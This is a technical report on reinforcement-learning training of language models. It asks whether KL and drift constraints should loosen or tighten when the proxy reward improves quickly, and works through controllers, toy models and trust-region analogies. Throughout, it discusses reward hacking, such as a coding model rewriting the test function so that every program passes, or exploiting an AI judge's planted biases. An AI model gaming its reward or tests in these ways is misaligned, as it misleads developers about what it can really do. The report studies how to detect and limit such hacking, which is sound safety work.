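# Safety constraints whose strength depends on how fast the proxy objective is improving

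## Proxy rewards, constraints and two opposite rules

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Designers of language models can rarely score what they want, such as a helpful answer or a sound program, so they score a measurable proxy, such as another model's rating or the results of a set of tests. Because the proxy is imperfect, many training methods also constrain the model, usually by limiting how far it can differ from the version that existed before this stage of training. The strength of the constraint is often fixed, but some methods change it during training, and a few of these base the change on how fast the score is improving. Whether fast improvement should loosen or tighten the constraint is an open question.

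In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a run that shows the difficulty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with about four billion parameters, to write programs for a family of puzzles in a syntax they had invented. At first the model could not solve the puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues began with a warm-up that gave partial credit for each test passed, then switched to a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 training steps (a step is one round of sampling outputs and updating the model), fewer than 1% of programs earned the reward. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family.

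Suppose an engineer watching such a run has only the curve to go on, and can change the limit on how far the model moves as the curve steepens. If the model has learned to solve the puzzles, as it had here, a tight limit slows the learning that the run is meant to produce. But the curve could look the same if the model had stumbled on a way to redefine the function that runs the tests, so that every program passes. A loose limit would then help the trick to spread.

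### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the measurable score that training maximizes in place of what the designers want. The true reward is what the designers want. In experiments, the term can also mean a better measure than the proxy that stands in for what they want, often called the "gold reward". A reward exploit is a behaviour that earns proxy reward through a flaw in the proxy, and reward hacking is the use of such an exploit. The onset of an exploit is the training step at which it becomes established, as defined by a stated threshold.

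Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It can happen without the model using any single identifiable trick. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on training from human feedback, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts. Its true reward falls because the proxy is an imperfect measure.

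Much of this vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well with the reward model. An early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used 60,000 human comparisons of summaries to train models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Human labelers liked the results, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the labelers' choices were already a flawed proxy for summary quality before the reward model added any errors.

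Replacing the people with AI judges or automatic checkers does not remove the problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an AI judge brings its own blind spots into the reward. Automatic checkers for mathematics and code look more objective, but they typically reward a correct final answer whether the model reached it by sound reasoning or by guessing.

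### Penalties, limits and multipliers

Reinforcement learning calls the model a policy, written π: for each prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible response y. The standard objective in RLHF is to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, the frozen model from which training starts, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy, called drift here. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. The most relevant here is that it keeps the policy near the range of responses on which the reward model's scores are valid.

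To compute the divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π_ref, and average over the responses that π produces. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. If training raises one of them to 99%, the drift is

$$0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.50} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.50} \approx 0.64 \text{ nats},$$

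a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Now suppose the reference policy gave one response only 1%, and training raises it to 50%. That is again a move of 49 percentage points, but the drift comes to about 1.61 nats, two and a half times as much. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty in these terms, as a payment for making likely what was unlikely under the reference policy. A real language model has far too many responses for an exact sum, so the code works from samples. In the usual form, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, it charges β times the difference in log-probability at each token (a word or piece of a word) and usually adds the reward at the end of the response.

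The choice of β strongly affects how often the best policy under the objective uses an exploit. That policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the response with a 1% reference probability is an exploit whose proxy reward is one point higher than that of the honest response. The best policy then uses the exploit 7% of the time at β = 0.5, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

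A hard limit instead leaves the reward alone and rules out every policy whose drift exceeds some number ε. In the example, a limit of 2.09 nats and a penalty coefficient of 0.2 lead to the same policy, with the exploit at 60%. If the exploit's advantage doubles to two points, the limit still holds its share at 60%. The penalty lets it climb to 99.6%, even though the coefficient hasn't changed, because the extra reward outweighs the penalty for the extra drift.

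The Lagrange multiplier connects the two. It is a penalty weight that training adjusts until the policy meets a stated limit. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls, to zero if necessary, while it is under. If the exploit's advantage doubles in the example, the multiplier must rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to hold drift at 2.09 nats. A limit above 4.61 nats, the most drift possible in the example, would never bind, so the multiplier would be zero. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves this pattern for a related limit, on the mix of perspectives in a model's answers. For every binding limit short of an exact match, some positive penalty gives the same best policy, and for a limit that does not bind, a zero penalty is enough.

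Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise equate the KL penalty with a limit on drift. They call KL control "a last-resort hedge" because it reduces the damage that a bad proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. That seems right, and it matters for the rest of this report because changing the strength of the constraint can only change how far the policy moves under a flawed reward.

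Constraint strength covers both forms, with opposite signs: a higher penalty coefficient is stricter, and so is a lower limit.

### What a controller can respond to

A controller is a rule that automatically changes constraint strength during the run. Engineers often use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It calculates the error, which is the gap between a measured quantity and its target, then adds together responses to the error's current size, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

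In *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, the controller adjusts β based on drift per token. The target drift is 0.15, and the weights are 0.30 for the proportional part, 0.05 for the integral part and 0.10 for the derivative part. Suppose the drift is now 0.25, so the error is 0.10, up from 0.06 at the previous update, and the errors so far add up to 1.0. The proportional part then raises β by 3%, the integral part by 5% and the derivative part by 0.4%. The integral part responds to a modest but persistent excess, while the derivative part responds to a fast-growing error before it becomes large.

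The same mechanism can take different inputs, and the choice of input matters more here than the mechanism. The simplest input is time. In one experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty in each round of training was the original β divided by the round number, so it loosened on a preset schedule regardless of how the run was going. This did clearly better than a fixed β, though not as well as replacing the reference policy with the latest model after each round.

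The traditional input is drift from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could drift by quite different amounts. For some experiments, they therefore raised β when drift was above a target and lowered it when drift was below. They changed β by at most 2% per update, so doubling it took at least 35 updates. *ClaHF* (2026), a method for classification tasks, still uses a drift controller descended from theirs.

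A third possibility is safety cost, where a separate model scores how harmful a response is. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes out the full Safe RLHF objective, which has a KL penalty on drift and a hard limit on the average cost. In the original *Safe RLHF* (2023), training alternates between updating the language model and updating a Lagrange multiplier, using a moving average of recent costs to estimate the policy's current average cost.

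The remaining two inputs come from the proxy reward itself. The reward level is its current value. Proxy speed is the change per training step in the proxy reward, which is smoothed because individual batches are noisy. The two are easy to confuse, but one is often high when the other is low. Just after step 450, the puzzle run had a low reward level and a high proxy speed. Once the model had solved the family, the level was near its maximum and the speed was near zero. A rule that tightens above a certain reward level would have had no effect when the engineer had to choose.

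Few published methods base the constraint directly on how fast the proxy is improving. *SAFE* (Maity, 2026) describes one, a controller that raises the allowed drift when the smoothed reward climbs faster than a target rate. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect, coming from controllers with other inputs and from runs in which researchers tracked the proxy alongside the true reward or a known exploit but did not adjust the constraint in response.

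Proxy speed is also an ambiguous quantity, in two separate ways. One concerns movement. Speed per step is the product of two things:

$$\frac{\text{reward gained}}{\text{step}} = \frac{\text{reward gained}}{\text{nat of drift}} \times \frac{\text{nats of drift}}{\text{step}}$$

A run that gains 0.01 of reward per step while drifting 0.1 nats per step gains 0.1 of reward per nat. Another run with the same reward per step and a fifth of the drift gains 0.5 per nat. Their reward curves look identical when plotted against steps but very different when plotted against drift, and Lambert notes that researchers plot overoptimization curves both ways. Raising the learning rate may increase the reward gained per step without changing the reward gained per nat.

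The other ambiguity concerns what the reward consists of. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise. Averaged over the noise, the proxy's speed is therefore the speed of the true reward plus the speed of the bias. A proxy speed of 0.01 per step could come entirely from the true reward, or the true reward could be falling by 0.005 per step while the bias rises by 0.015. They define reward hacking as a rising bias with a flat or falling true reward. A controller that receives only the proxy speed cannot distinguish reward hacking from real progress, unless the size of that speed happens to carry some information about its parts.

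### Loosen or tighten

A relaxing rule weakens the constraint when proxy speed is high. A tightening rule strengthens it.

The case for relaxing the constraint is that it should not hinder productive learning. Real learning can be abrupt, as the puzzle run showed, and *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It analyses training with automatic checkers on a mixture of shorter and longer problems. Before the model can reliably produce a correct long solution, most of the reward on long problems comes from lucky guesses, which teach it little. Under the paper's assumptions, the result is a long plateau near zero and then a rapid rise, repeated at each new level of difficulty. A tightening rule would strengthen the constraint during each of those rises. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also cite large reasoning runs that succeeded without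 a KL penalty, which gives some reason to think that useful policies can lie far from the reference policy.

That last point supports a weak constraint in general more than it supports one that weakens in response to speed. The argument for using speed also needs the premise that drift is worth the risk only when it brings some gain. A relaxing rule then allows drift while the proxy reward is rising and restricts it when the rise stops. This is sensible if the drift increases true reward.

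The reason for the tightening rule is that sudden success may come from an exploit. Exploits can also spread quickly once training has found them. When Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in an AI judge, six of their eight combinations of dataset and bias led to reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, use of the shortcut then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps.

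It is also hard to predict when hacking will set in. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks with loopholes and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. The onset varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses sampled per problem, and it differed between repeated runs of the same recipe. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach it. A fixed schedule would therefore often tighten the constraint at the wrong time. This is a reason to rely on a signal measured during training, and proxy speed takes no extra work to measure.

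Loosening the constraint during an exploit can leave a model that has learned to cheat, whereas tightening it during real learning may only slow training. As Lambert observes, a higher KL penalty can mean more training steps to reach the same drift. But the harm is limited to delay only if the tighter constraint still allows the drift that the solution requires. A hard limit below that level would have kept the puzzle run on its plateau, however long it continued.

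## What feedback theory says about relaxing on success

Any rule that sets a constraint's strength by how fast the proxy reward rises creates a feedback loop. The constraint affects how fast the policy drifts, drift affects how fast the reward rises, and that speed changes the constraint. The loop amplifies a speedup if the rule responds by loosening the constraint, and damps it if the rule responds by tightening it. The effect is the same whether the speedup came from learning or from an exploit.

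### A toy model of the loop

Let D be the current drift and τ the allowed limit. Suppose that each training step closes a fraction a of the gap between them, and that each extra nat of drift adds p to the proxy reward. Then

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = a(\tau - D), \qquad v = p\,\frac{dD}{dt},$$

where v is the proxy speed. The controller sets the limit by

$$\tau = \tau_0 + K(v - v^*).$$

Here τ₀ is a baseline limit, v* is a target speed and K is the controller's gain. A positive K gives a relaxing rule, a negative K gives a tightening rule, and K = 0 leaves the limit fixed. The limit depends on the speed and the speed depends on the limit, so the two have to be solved together:

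$$v = \frac{pa\,(\tau_0 - Kv^* - D)}{1 - Kpa}.$$

An extra unit of speed raises the limit by K, and the wider gap adds Kpa to the speed. That addition raises the limit again, and after all the rounds the original unit has become 1/(1 − Kpa) units. With Kpa = 0.5 the loop doubles any disturbance, and with Kpa = −0.5 it reduces the disturbance to two-thirds. If Kpa reaches 1, the rounds stop shrinking and the limit moves until it reaches a bound the designer has set.

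With a = 0.02, p = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.30 nats, v* = 0.001 and no initial drift, a relaxing rule with K = 50 gives an initial speed of 0.01 × (0.30 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.005 per step. A tightening rule with K = −50 gives 0.01 × (0.30 + 0.05)/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.0023 per step.

| | Fixed limit | Relaxing (K = 50) | Tightening (K = −50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial limit (nats) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Initial proxy speed (per step) | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.0023 |
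| Drift after 25 steps | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Drift after 100 steps | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Resting drift | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the relaxing rule ends up stricter than the fixed limit and the tightening rule ends up looser, because the proxy speed at rest is zero, which is below the target. The sign of K mainly changes the path the runs take, since all three would settle at 0.30 if the target were zero.

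This weakens the case against relaxing. If training always ran until it settled, and the final constraint alone decided how often the policy used an exploit, the sign would hardly matter. The path matters partly because engineers often stop runs before they settle, and after 25 steps the relaxing run has drifted a third further than the fixed one. It also matters because a policy may not unlearn an exploit it picked up while the limit was loose.

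A bigger worry is that p can change. The designer chooses K, and the learning rate largely determines a, but p depends on what the policy has found. An exploit that earns a lot of reward for little drift raises p. If p jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 when drift is 0.10, proxy speed rises from 0.0020 to 0.0036 under the fixed limit, from 0.0017 to 0.0024 under the tightening rule, and from 0.003 to 0.027 under the relaxing rule. The relaxing rule would then set the limit at 1.6 nats. At p = 1 the loop has no stable response. A real breakthrough would also raise p, and then the amplification would be welcome. But a gain that looked safe during ordinary learning is a poor guide to how the loop will behave in either case.

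The equations are crude, since reward per nat usually changes with drift, and a policy already well inside its limit gains nothing from a looser limit. They predict the direction of the effect better than its size.

### What the integral term adds up

The controller so far has only a proportional part. A PID controller also adds up past errors. If R is the smoothed proxy reward, the error at step k is the latest change in R minus the target, and in the sum of these errors all the intermediate values cancel:

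$$\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(R_k - R_{k-1} - v^*\right) = R_t - R_0 - v^* t.$$

The integral part of a speed controller responds to how far the reward is from a line that rises by v* per step. If the smoothed reward goes from 0.40 to 0.70 in 200 steps and the target is 0.001 per step, the integral sums to 0.10. The sum is the same whether the gain came steadily or in one burst at step 20.

Cruise control works the same way. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) uses it as a running example of a controller with proportional and integral parts. The car's accumulated speed error is its distance ahead of or behind an imaginary car that has kept to the set speed. When the car goes too fast, cruise control closes the throttle, as a tightening rule would, whereas a relaxing rule would open it.

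The integral part can move the resting point a long way, unlike the proportional part. With a target of zero, an integral gain of 1 and no proportional part, each nat of drift raises reward by 0.5, which raises the limit by 0.5 nats. Drift then settles at 0.30/(1 − 0.5) = 0.60 nats. If the gain is −1 instead, drift settles at 0.20 nats.

A positive target is also a problem because the line keeps rising and many rewards cannot. A pass rate, for example, never exceeds 1, so with a target of 0.001 per step, the sum must be negative after 1,000 steps, however well training has gone. The integral part of a relaxing rule then holds the limit below its baseline and keeps lowering it while the reward stays flat. The integral part of a tightening rule does the reverse and loosens the limit on a policy that has stopped improving.

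The naive tightening rule is flawed because it loosens the constraint when the proxy reward rises more slowly than the target speed. Åström and Murray prove that if a system with integral control settles, its error must be zero. Here, zero error means a proxy reward that keeps rising at the target speed. The controller would keep loosening the constraint until the reward rose that fast or the controller hit its upper bound, and a policy with nothing left to learn could only produce that rise by exploiting the proxy. A tightening rule should probably ignore speeds below the target. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) sets a precedent with a safety-cost controller whose derivative term acts only when cost is rising.

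### Noise, lag and windup

The controller has to estimate proxy speed from noisy batches, commonly with an exponential moving average. Maity, for example, keeps 95% of the old average at each step and takes 5% from the new batch. If the average reward of a batch has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the step-to-step change in the smoothed reward has a standard deviation of about 0.001. That is as large as the target speed in the example above, and with a gain of 50 it makes the limit move randomly by about 0.05 nats.

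Åström and Murray warn that derivative action amplifies measurement noise. They cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% of the controllers used only proportional and integral action and 3.7% also used derivative action. In a controller that responds to how fast the reward is improving, the proportional part already uses the reward's derivative, so the derivative part uses its second derivative, which is noisier still.

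Heavier smoothing reduces noise but adds delay. Keeping 99% of the old average instead of 95% cuts the noise in the estimated speed to a fifth, but raises the average age of the information from 19 steps to 99.

A delay of 19 steps can matter because exploits can spread on a similar timescale. Suppose the share of responses that use an exploit follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 10% to 90% in 44 steps, and proxy reward rises in proportion. The true proxy speed is highest when the share is 50%. With 95% smoothing, the estimated speed peaks about 12 steps later, when the share is about 77%. A relaxing rule therefore allows the most drift after the exploit has taken over most responses, and it tightens once there is little left to prevent. A tightening rule has the same delay and reaches full strength only at 77%, but it at least tightens as the exploit spreads to that point.

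Delay also means that tightening does not always damp the loop. If the controller reacts to the raw speed of the previous step, a tightening rule with Kpa below about −1 overcorrects, and the limit swings between too strict and too loose. Smoothing largely prevents this: in the numerical example, with 95% smoothing, the tightening rule stays stable until Kpa reaches about −39. The same smoothing raises the relaxing rule's threshold only from 1 to about 1.4.

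The integral part adds a longer delay. In one of Åström and Murray's simulations, a car under cruise control slows down on a hill so steep that even full throttle restores its speed only gradually. The speed error keeps accumulating while the throttle is at its limit, which engineers call integral windup. The car regains its set speed 25 seconds into the simulation, but by then the accumulated error is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and does not settle until about 40 seconds.

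Success can cause integral windup in a training run. Suppose proxy speed is 0.005 for 50 steps, against a target of 0.001. The sum of errors grows by 0.2. If the reward then stops rising, the sum falls by only 0.001 per step and takes 200 steps to clear. Until then, the integral part of a relaxing rule holds the limit above its baseline, so an exploit that appears during that time faces a constraint loosened by earlier, possibly genuine learning. If the limit is already at its maximum, the sum can keep growing with no visible effect, and the controller has to clear the excess later.

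A standard remedy is to feed the difference between the requested and applied limits back into the sum. Another is to clamp the sum. Maity clamps it to between −1 and 1, and the 0.2 in this example would never leave that range. Both remedies shorten the delay, but neither gives the controller information about what caused the rise.

### Optimizers that relax on success

Numerical optimization has long used rules that loosen a limit after success, and they are the best precedent for a relaxing rule. The main family is trust-region methods. To minimize a function f, such a method builds a simple approximation m around the current point and looks for the lowest value of m within some radius. It then computes f at the proposed point and compares the two:

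$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual decrease in } f}{\text{decrease predicted by } m}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the approximation is reliable at this distance, so the method can use a larger radius, while a low ratio means it is unreliable. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, list the usual thresholds as 0.25 and 0.75. For a step that reaches the edge of the region, typical settings halve the radius if the ratio is below the lower threshold, double it if the ratio is above the upper one, and otherwise leave it unchanged. They also report a sensitivity analysis by Gould and colleagues that recommended thresholds of 0.0001 and 0.99, which would make the method slower to shrink or enlarge the radius. The version in *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) cuts the radius to a quarter after a poor step, and doubles it after a good one only if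 the step reached the edge. That condition would suit drift limits too, as there is no reason to loosen a limit that isn't binding.

Evolution strategies, which make a random change to the current solution and keep the result if it is better, use a simpler rule. According to *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015), the one-fifth success rule makes the changes larger when more than a fifth of attempts beat the current best and smaller when fewer do. Frequent success suggests that the changes are too small. Three groups discovered the rule independently. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) describes a version that doesn't require counting successes. It multiplies the size of the changes by some number F after a success and divides it by the fourth root of F after a failure, so one success and four failures leave it unchanged. *Linear Convergence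 of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains the one-fifth figure as a compromise between the best success rates on two test problems, the sphere and the corridor.

Relaxing on success is therefore a respectable idea, but neither trust-region methods nor the one-fifth rule responds to how fast the objective is improving. A trust-region method shrinks the radius after a step that was predicted to gain 50 and gains 5, but expands it after a step that was predicted to gain 0.010 and gains 0.009. The one-fifth rule counts successes and ignores their size.

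The more important difference is that these methods measure success on the function the user wants to minimize. A trust-region method uses an approximation to propose each step and the real function to evaluate it, while a controller that relaxes on proxy speed uses the proxy for both. The standard ratio test even enlarges the radius when the actual gain is far above the prediction. This is harmless when the gain is real by definition, but an unexpectedly large gain on a proxy should arouse suspicion.

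A trust region is also centered on the current point and moves with it, so a larger radius permits a longer next step. The threshold τ limits total drift from a fixed reference policy, so raising it admits policies that may be far from anything the designers have checked.

Multi-fidelity optimization more closely resembles training on a proxy. Engineers use it when an accurate simulation takes too much computation to run often and a rougher one is available. Dixon, Bomarito and colleagues (2025), in *BISTRO*, review trust-region methods that use the rough simulation to choose steps and set the size of the region by how well the rough and accurate objectives agree. They warn that a misleading rough model can make such a method slower than ignoring that model. The rough model is usually misleading near the true optimum, because the two objectives rarely have the same optimum. Their own algorithm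 therefore uses the rough model's shape to cover most of the distance and abandons the trust region near the end. If proxy rewards behave similarly, agreement early in a run is weak evidence about agreement late in it.

A more sophisticated controller may also not make much difference. *A numerical study of radius update rules in trust-region algorithms* (Rieussec and Bastin, 2026) tested various radius rules with four ways of approximating the function's curvature. The approximation accounted for 96.5% of the variation in results and the radius rule for 1.6%. These were conventional optimization problems without a reward model, so the percentages will not carry over. But the explanation, that the rule controls the length of each step while the approximation determines its direction, seems general. By analogy, improving the proxy may help more than improving the controller.

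### A ratio test for true reward

Designers could copy the trust-region test more faithfully if they measured true reward from time to time. Every so often they would take a sample of the policy's responses and have experts grade them, or run a more thorough set of tests. The ratio would be

$$\rho = \frac{\text{gain in true reward since the last audit}}{\text{gain in proxy reward since the last audit}},$$

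with both rewards on a scale where an honest improvement moves them equally. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) gives the template, in which the expensive model supplies the actual decrease and the cheap model helps to supply the predicted one.

If the proxy reward is the true reward plus a bias, ρ is the fraction of the proxy gain that is real. Suppose the proxy has risen by 0.10. If the true reward has risen by 0.08, the ratio is 0.8 and the limit can go up, as long as the policy has reached it. If the true reward has risen by 0.02, the ratio is 0.2 and the limit should come down. If it has fallen by 0.05, the ratio is −0.5, and the designers would probably want to restore the previous checkpoint as well. Rieussec and Bastin's software also separates the decision to accept a step from the decision to resize the region. A policy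 with a ratio of 0.2 has still improved, so it can be worth keeping under a stricter limit.

After a delay for one audit, such a rule would have loosened the constraint on the puzzle run described earlier, but not on a policy that had rewritten the test function.

Estimating the ratio of true reward gain to proxy gain takes many graded responses. Suppose true reward is pass or fail, with a pass rate near 50%, and each audit grades 400 fresh responses. The difference between two audits then has a standard error of about 0.035. If the proxy has gained 0.10, the ratio has a standard error of 0.35, which is too large to tell 0.25 from 0.75 reliably. Reducing it to 0.125 takes 3,200 responses per audit, or 800 if the audit waits until the proxy has gained 0.20. It would therefore make sense to schedule audits by proxy reward gained instead of by number of steps. A fast rise in the proxy would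 then bring the next audit forward without tightening or loosening the constraint.

Multi-fidelity methods can reduce the amount of grading needed. The estimator in *BISTRO* would score a few responses with both measures and many more with the proxy alone, then use the average gap between the measures on the few to correct the proxy's average on the many. The result is unbiased even if the proxy is poor, but it is precise only when the two measures are closely correlated, and an exploit could weaken that correlation just when precision matters most. *Multi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) also computes its success ratio from noisy estimates of the most accurate function, so exact measurements are not essential.

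The convergence guarantee would not carry over. The methods in the multi-fidelity survey ensure convergence to an optimum of the high-fidelity model by requiring the low-fidelity model to match its value and gradient at the centre of the region. A few hundred expert grades cannot supply the gradient of the true reward with respect to billions of parameters. The test also fails if an exploit gets undeserved high scores from the graders as well as the proxy, since the ratio then stays near 1 and the rule keeps loosening the constraint.

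## What fast proxy gains reveal about the true reward

The ratio test depends on measurements of the true reward, which a controller that uses only proxy speed does not have. Proxy speed is the rate of change of the true reward plus the rate of change of the proxy's error (proxy reward minus true reward). Measuring this sum more precisely does not reveal how much comes from each.

### Two runs with one proxy curve

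Suppose a coding model can answer a prompt with response A, a weak program with a proxy reward of 0.2, or response B, which has a proxy reward of 1. The reference policy chooses B 1% of the time, and training raises that to 99%. In one run B is a correct program, but in the other it rewrites the tests and has a true reward of 0, while A's true reward is still 0.2.

| Share of response B | Proxy reward, both runs | True reward if B is correct | True reward if B is an exploit |
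|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 99% | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.002 |

Training uses only the proxy reward, so with the same random seed the two runs have the same policy at every step. Any rule based on proxy speed therefore sets the same constraint in both. A rule that relaxes the constraint when the proxy improves quickly helps the first run and harms the second, and a rule that tightens it does the reverse. Adding drift as a second input doesn't change this, because drift is also the same in both runs.

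Both kinds of run occur in practice. The puzzle run was of the first kind. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), accuracy on the training problems of two reasoning datasets rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. So a rule based on speed can be right only if it relies on prior knowledge of what usually causes fast gains in similar runs.

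Even the speed at which the error rises would be an imperfect guide to whether training is going wrong. Suppose a policy gives 50% to a mediocre response with a true reward of 0.5, 10% to the best response, worth 1, and 40% to worthless ones. The proxy wrongly scores the mediocre response at 0 and gets the rest right. If training moves the policy entirely to the best response, the proxy gains 0.90, of which 0.65 is a gain in true reward and 0.25 is a rise in the error (proxy minus true reward). Nothing has gone wrong, and the wrong score may even have helped. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy trained on the true reward can stay near a likely but mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time, and that scoring this response too low can keep the policy from getting stuck there. The proof covers a simple class of policies with one prompt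 and exact gradients.

### What to do about a fast gain

Bayes' theorem turns prior knowledge into a decision. Divide training into periods, and call a period fast if proxy speed exceeds some threshold. The odds that an exploit is behind a fast period are

$$\frac{P(\text{exploit}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{fast})} = \frac{P(\text{exploit})}{P(\text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{exploit})}{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{genuine})}.$$

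Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of training periods involve an exploit and that the proxy improves fast in 80% of those. Late in training, it also improves fast in 10% of genuine periods. Out of 1,000 late periods, 40 of the 50 exploit periods and 95 of the 950 genuine ones are then fast, so the probability that a fast period involves an exploit is 40/135, or about 30%. Early in training, when there is more to learn, suppose 60% of genuine periods are fast. That makes 570 genuine fast periods, and the probability drops to 40/610, or about 7%.

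Whether a 30% probability of an exploit is high enough to justify tightening the constraint depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let H be the harm from leaving the constraint loose during an exploit period, and D the harm from tightening it during a period of genuine improvement. If q is the probability of an exploit, tightening is better when qH > (1 − q)D.

| Period | Probability of an exploit | Tighten if H/D is above |
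|---|---|---|
| Early, fast | 6.6% | 14 |
| Early, slow | 2.6% | 38 |
| Late, fast | 30% | 2.4 |
| Late, slow | 1.2% | 86 |

If H is ten times D, the designer should tighten the constraint after a fast gain late in training, but not after one early in training. A strict constraint is best throughout if H is a hundred times D, and a loose one is best if H is only twice D, so proxy speed affects the decision only between these extremes. H is probably low if engineers will test the model thoroughly and can go back to an earlier checkpoint, and high if an exploit could reach deployment unnoticed.

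The 7% figure may justify a loose constraint early in training, but it doesn't by itself support a rule that loosens the constraint when the proxy improves quickly, because a fast period is still more suspicious than a slow one. Speed would be reassuring only if fast periods were more common in genuine learning than under exploits, which here means that more than 80% of genuine periods would have to be fast.

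A better argument for relaxing is that tightening probably holds back more progress when the model is learning quickly, which makes D larger. Suppose that early in training H is 40, and D is 1 in a slow period and 4 in a fast one. H/D is then 40 in slow periods, just above the threshold of 38, and 10 in fast periods, below the threshold of 14. The best policy is to tighten when progress is slow and loosen when it is fast, as a relaxing rule does. In this example, that policy can be best only if D is at least 2.7 times as high in fast periods as in slow ones early in training, and 36 times as high late in training. A relaxing rule that switches off after the early stage is therefore easier to defend than one that runs throughout. Both minimums are higher if fast exploits also do more harm than slow ones.

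A result by Shang and colleagues gives some reason to expect fewer exploit periods early in training. If the proxy is wrong only about responses that are rare enough under the initial policy, training on it stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time. But the guarantee weakens quickly, because those responses must be exponentially rarer the longer training runs.

The 5% should also come from the training recipe in use. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Their simulator is one way to forecast the onset. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted the median onset for a larger model under new recipes with a typical error of about 11%.

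Designers can also use evidence other than speed. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, probed coding models for the ability to predict which wrong answers the tests would accept. The probe's score forecast the later onset and severity of hacking while the visible rate was still low. Suppose such a probe gives a warning in 70% of exploit periods and 10% of genuine ones, independently of speed. A warning then multiplies the odds of an exploit by seven, which raises the probability for the late fast period from 30% to about 75%. The absence of a warning cuts the odds to a third, which lowers the probability to about 12%.

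### When a weak penalty speeds up real learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give conditions under which the true reward rises quickly. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Suppose some response y has a true reward r(y) that exceeds the policy's initial average V₀ by more than γ. Razin and colleagues prove that there are proxies, at almost any level of overall accuracy that still ranks y first, under which the true reward gains γ within a time of order 1/π_ref(y). The KL coefficient must satisfy

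$$\beta \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(1-\rho)^4}{8\left(\frac{1}{2e} - 2\ln \pi_{\min}\right)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{V_0+\gamma+1}{r(y)+1},$$

where π_min is the reference probability of the least likely response. The pull towards y is weak while y is rare, so the penalty has to be weaker still.

The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response. The condition is also very strict. With V₀ = 0, γ = 0.5, r(y) = 1, a 1% reference probability for y and a π_min of one in a million, β can be at most about 0.0000002. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a higher β might also work, but the formula is little help in choosing one.

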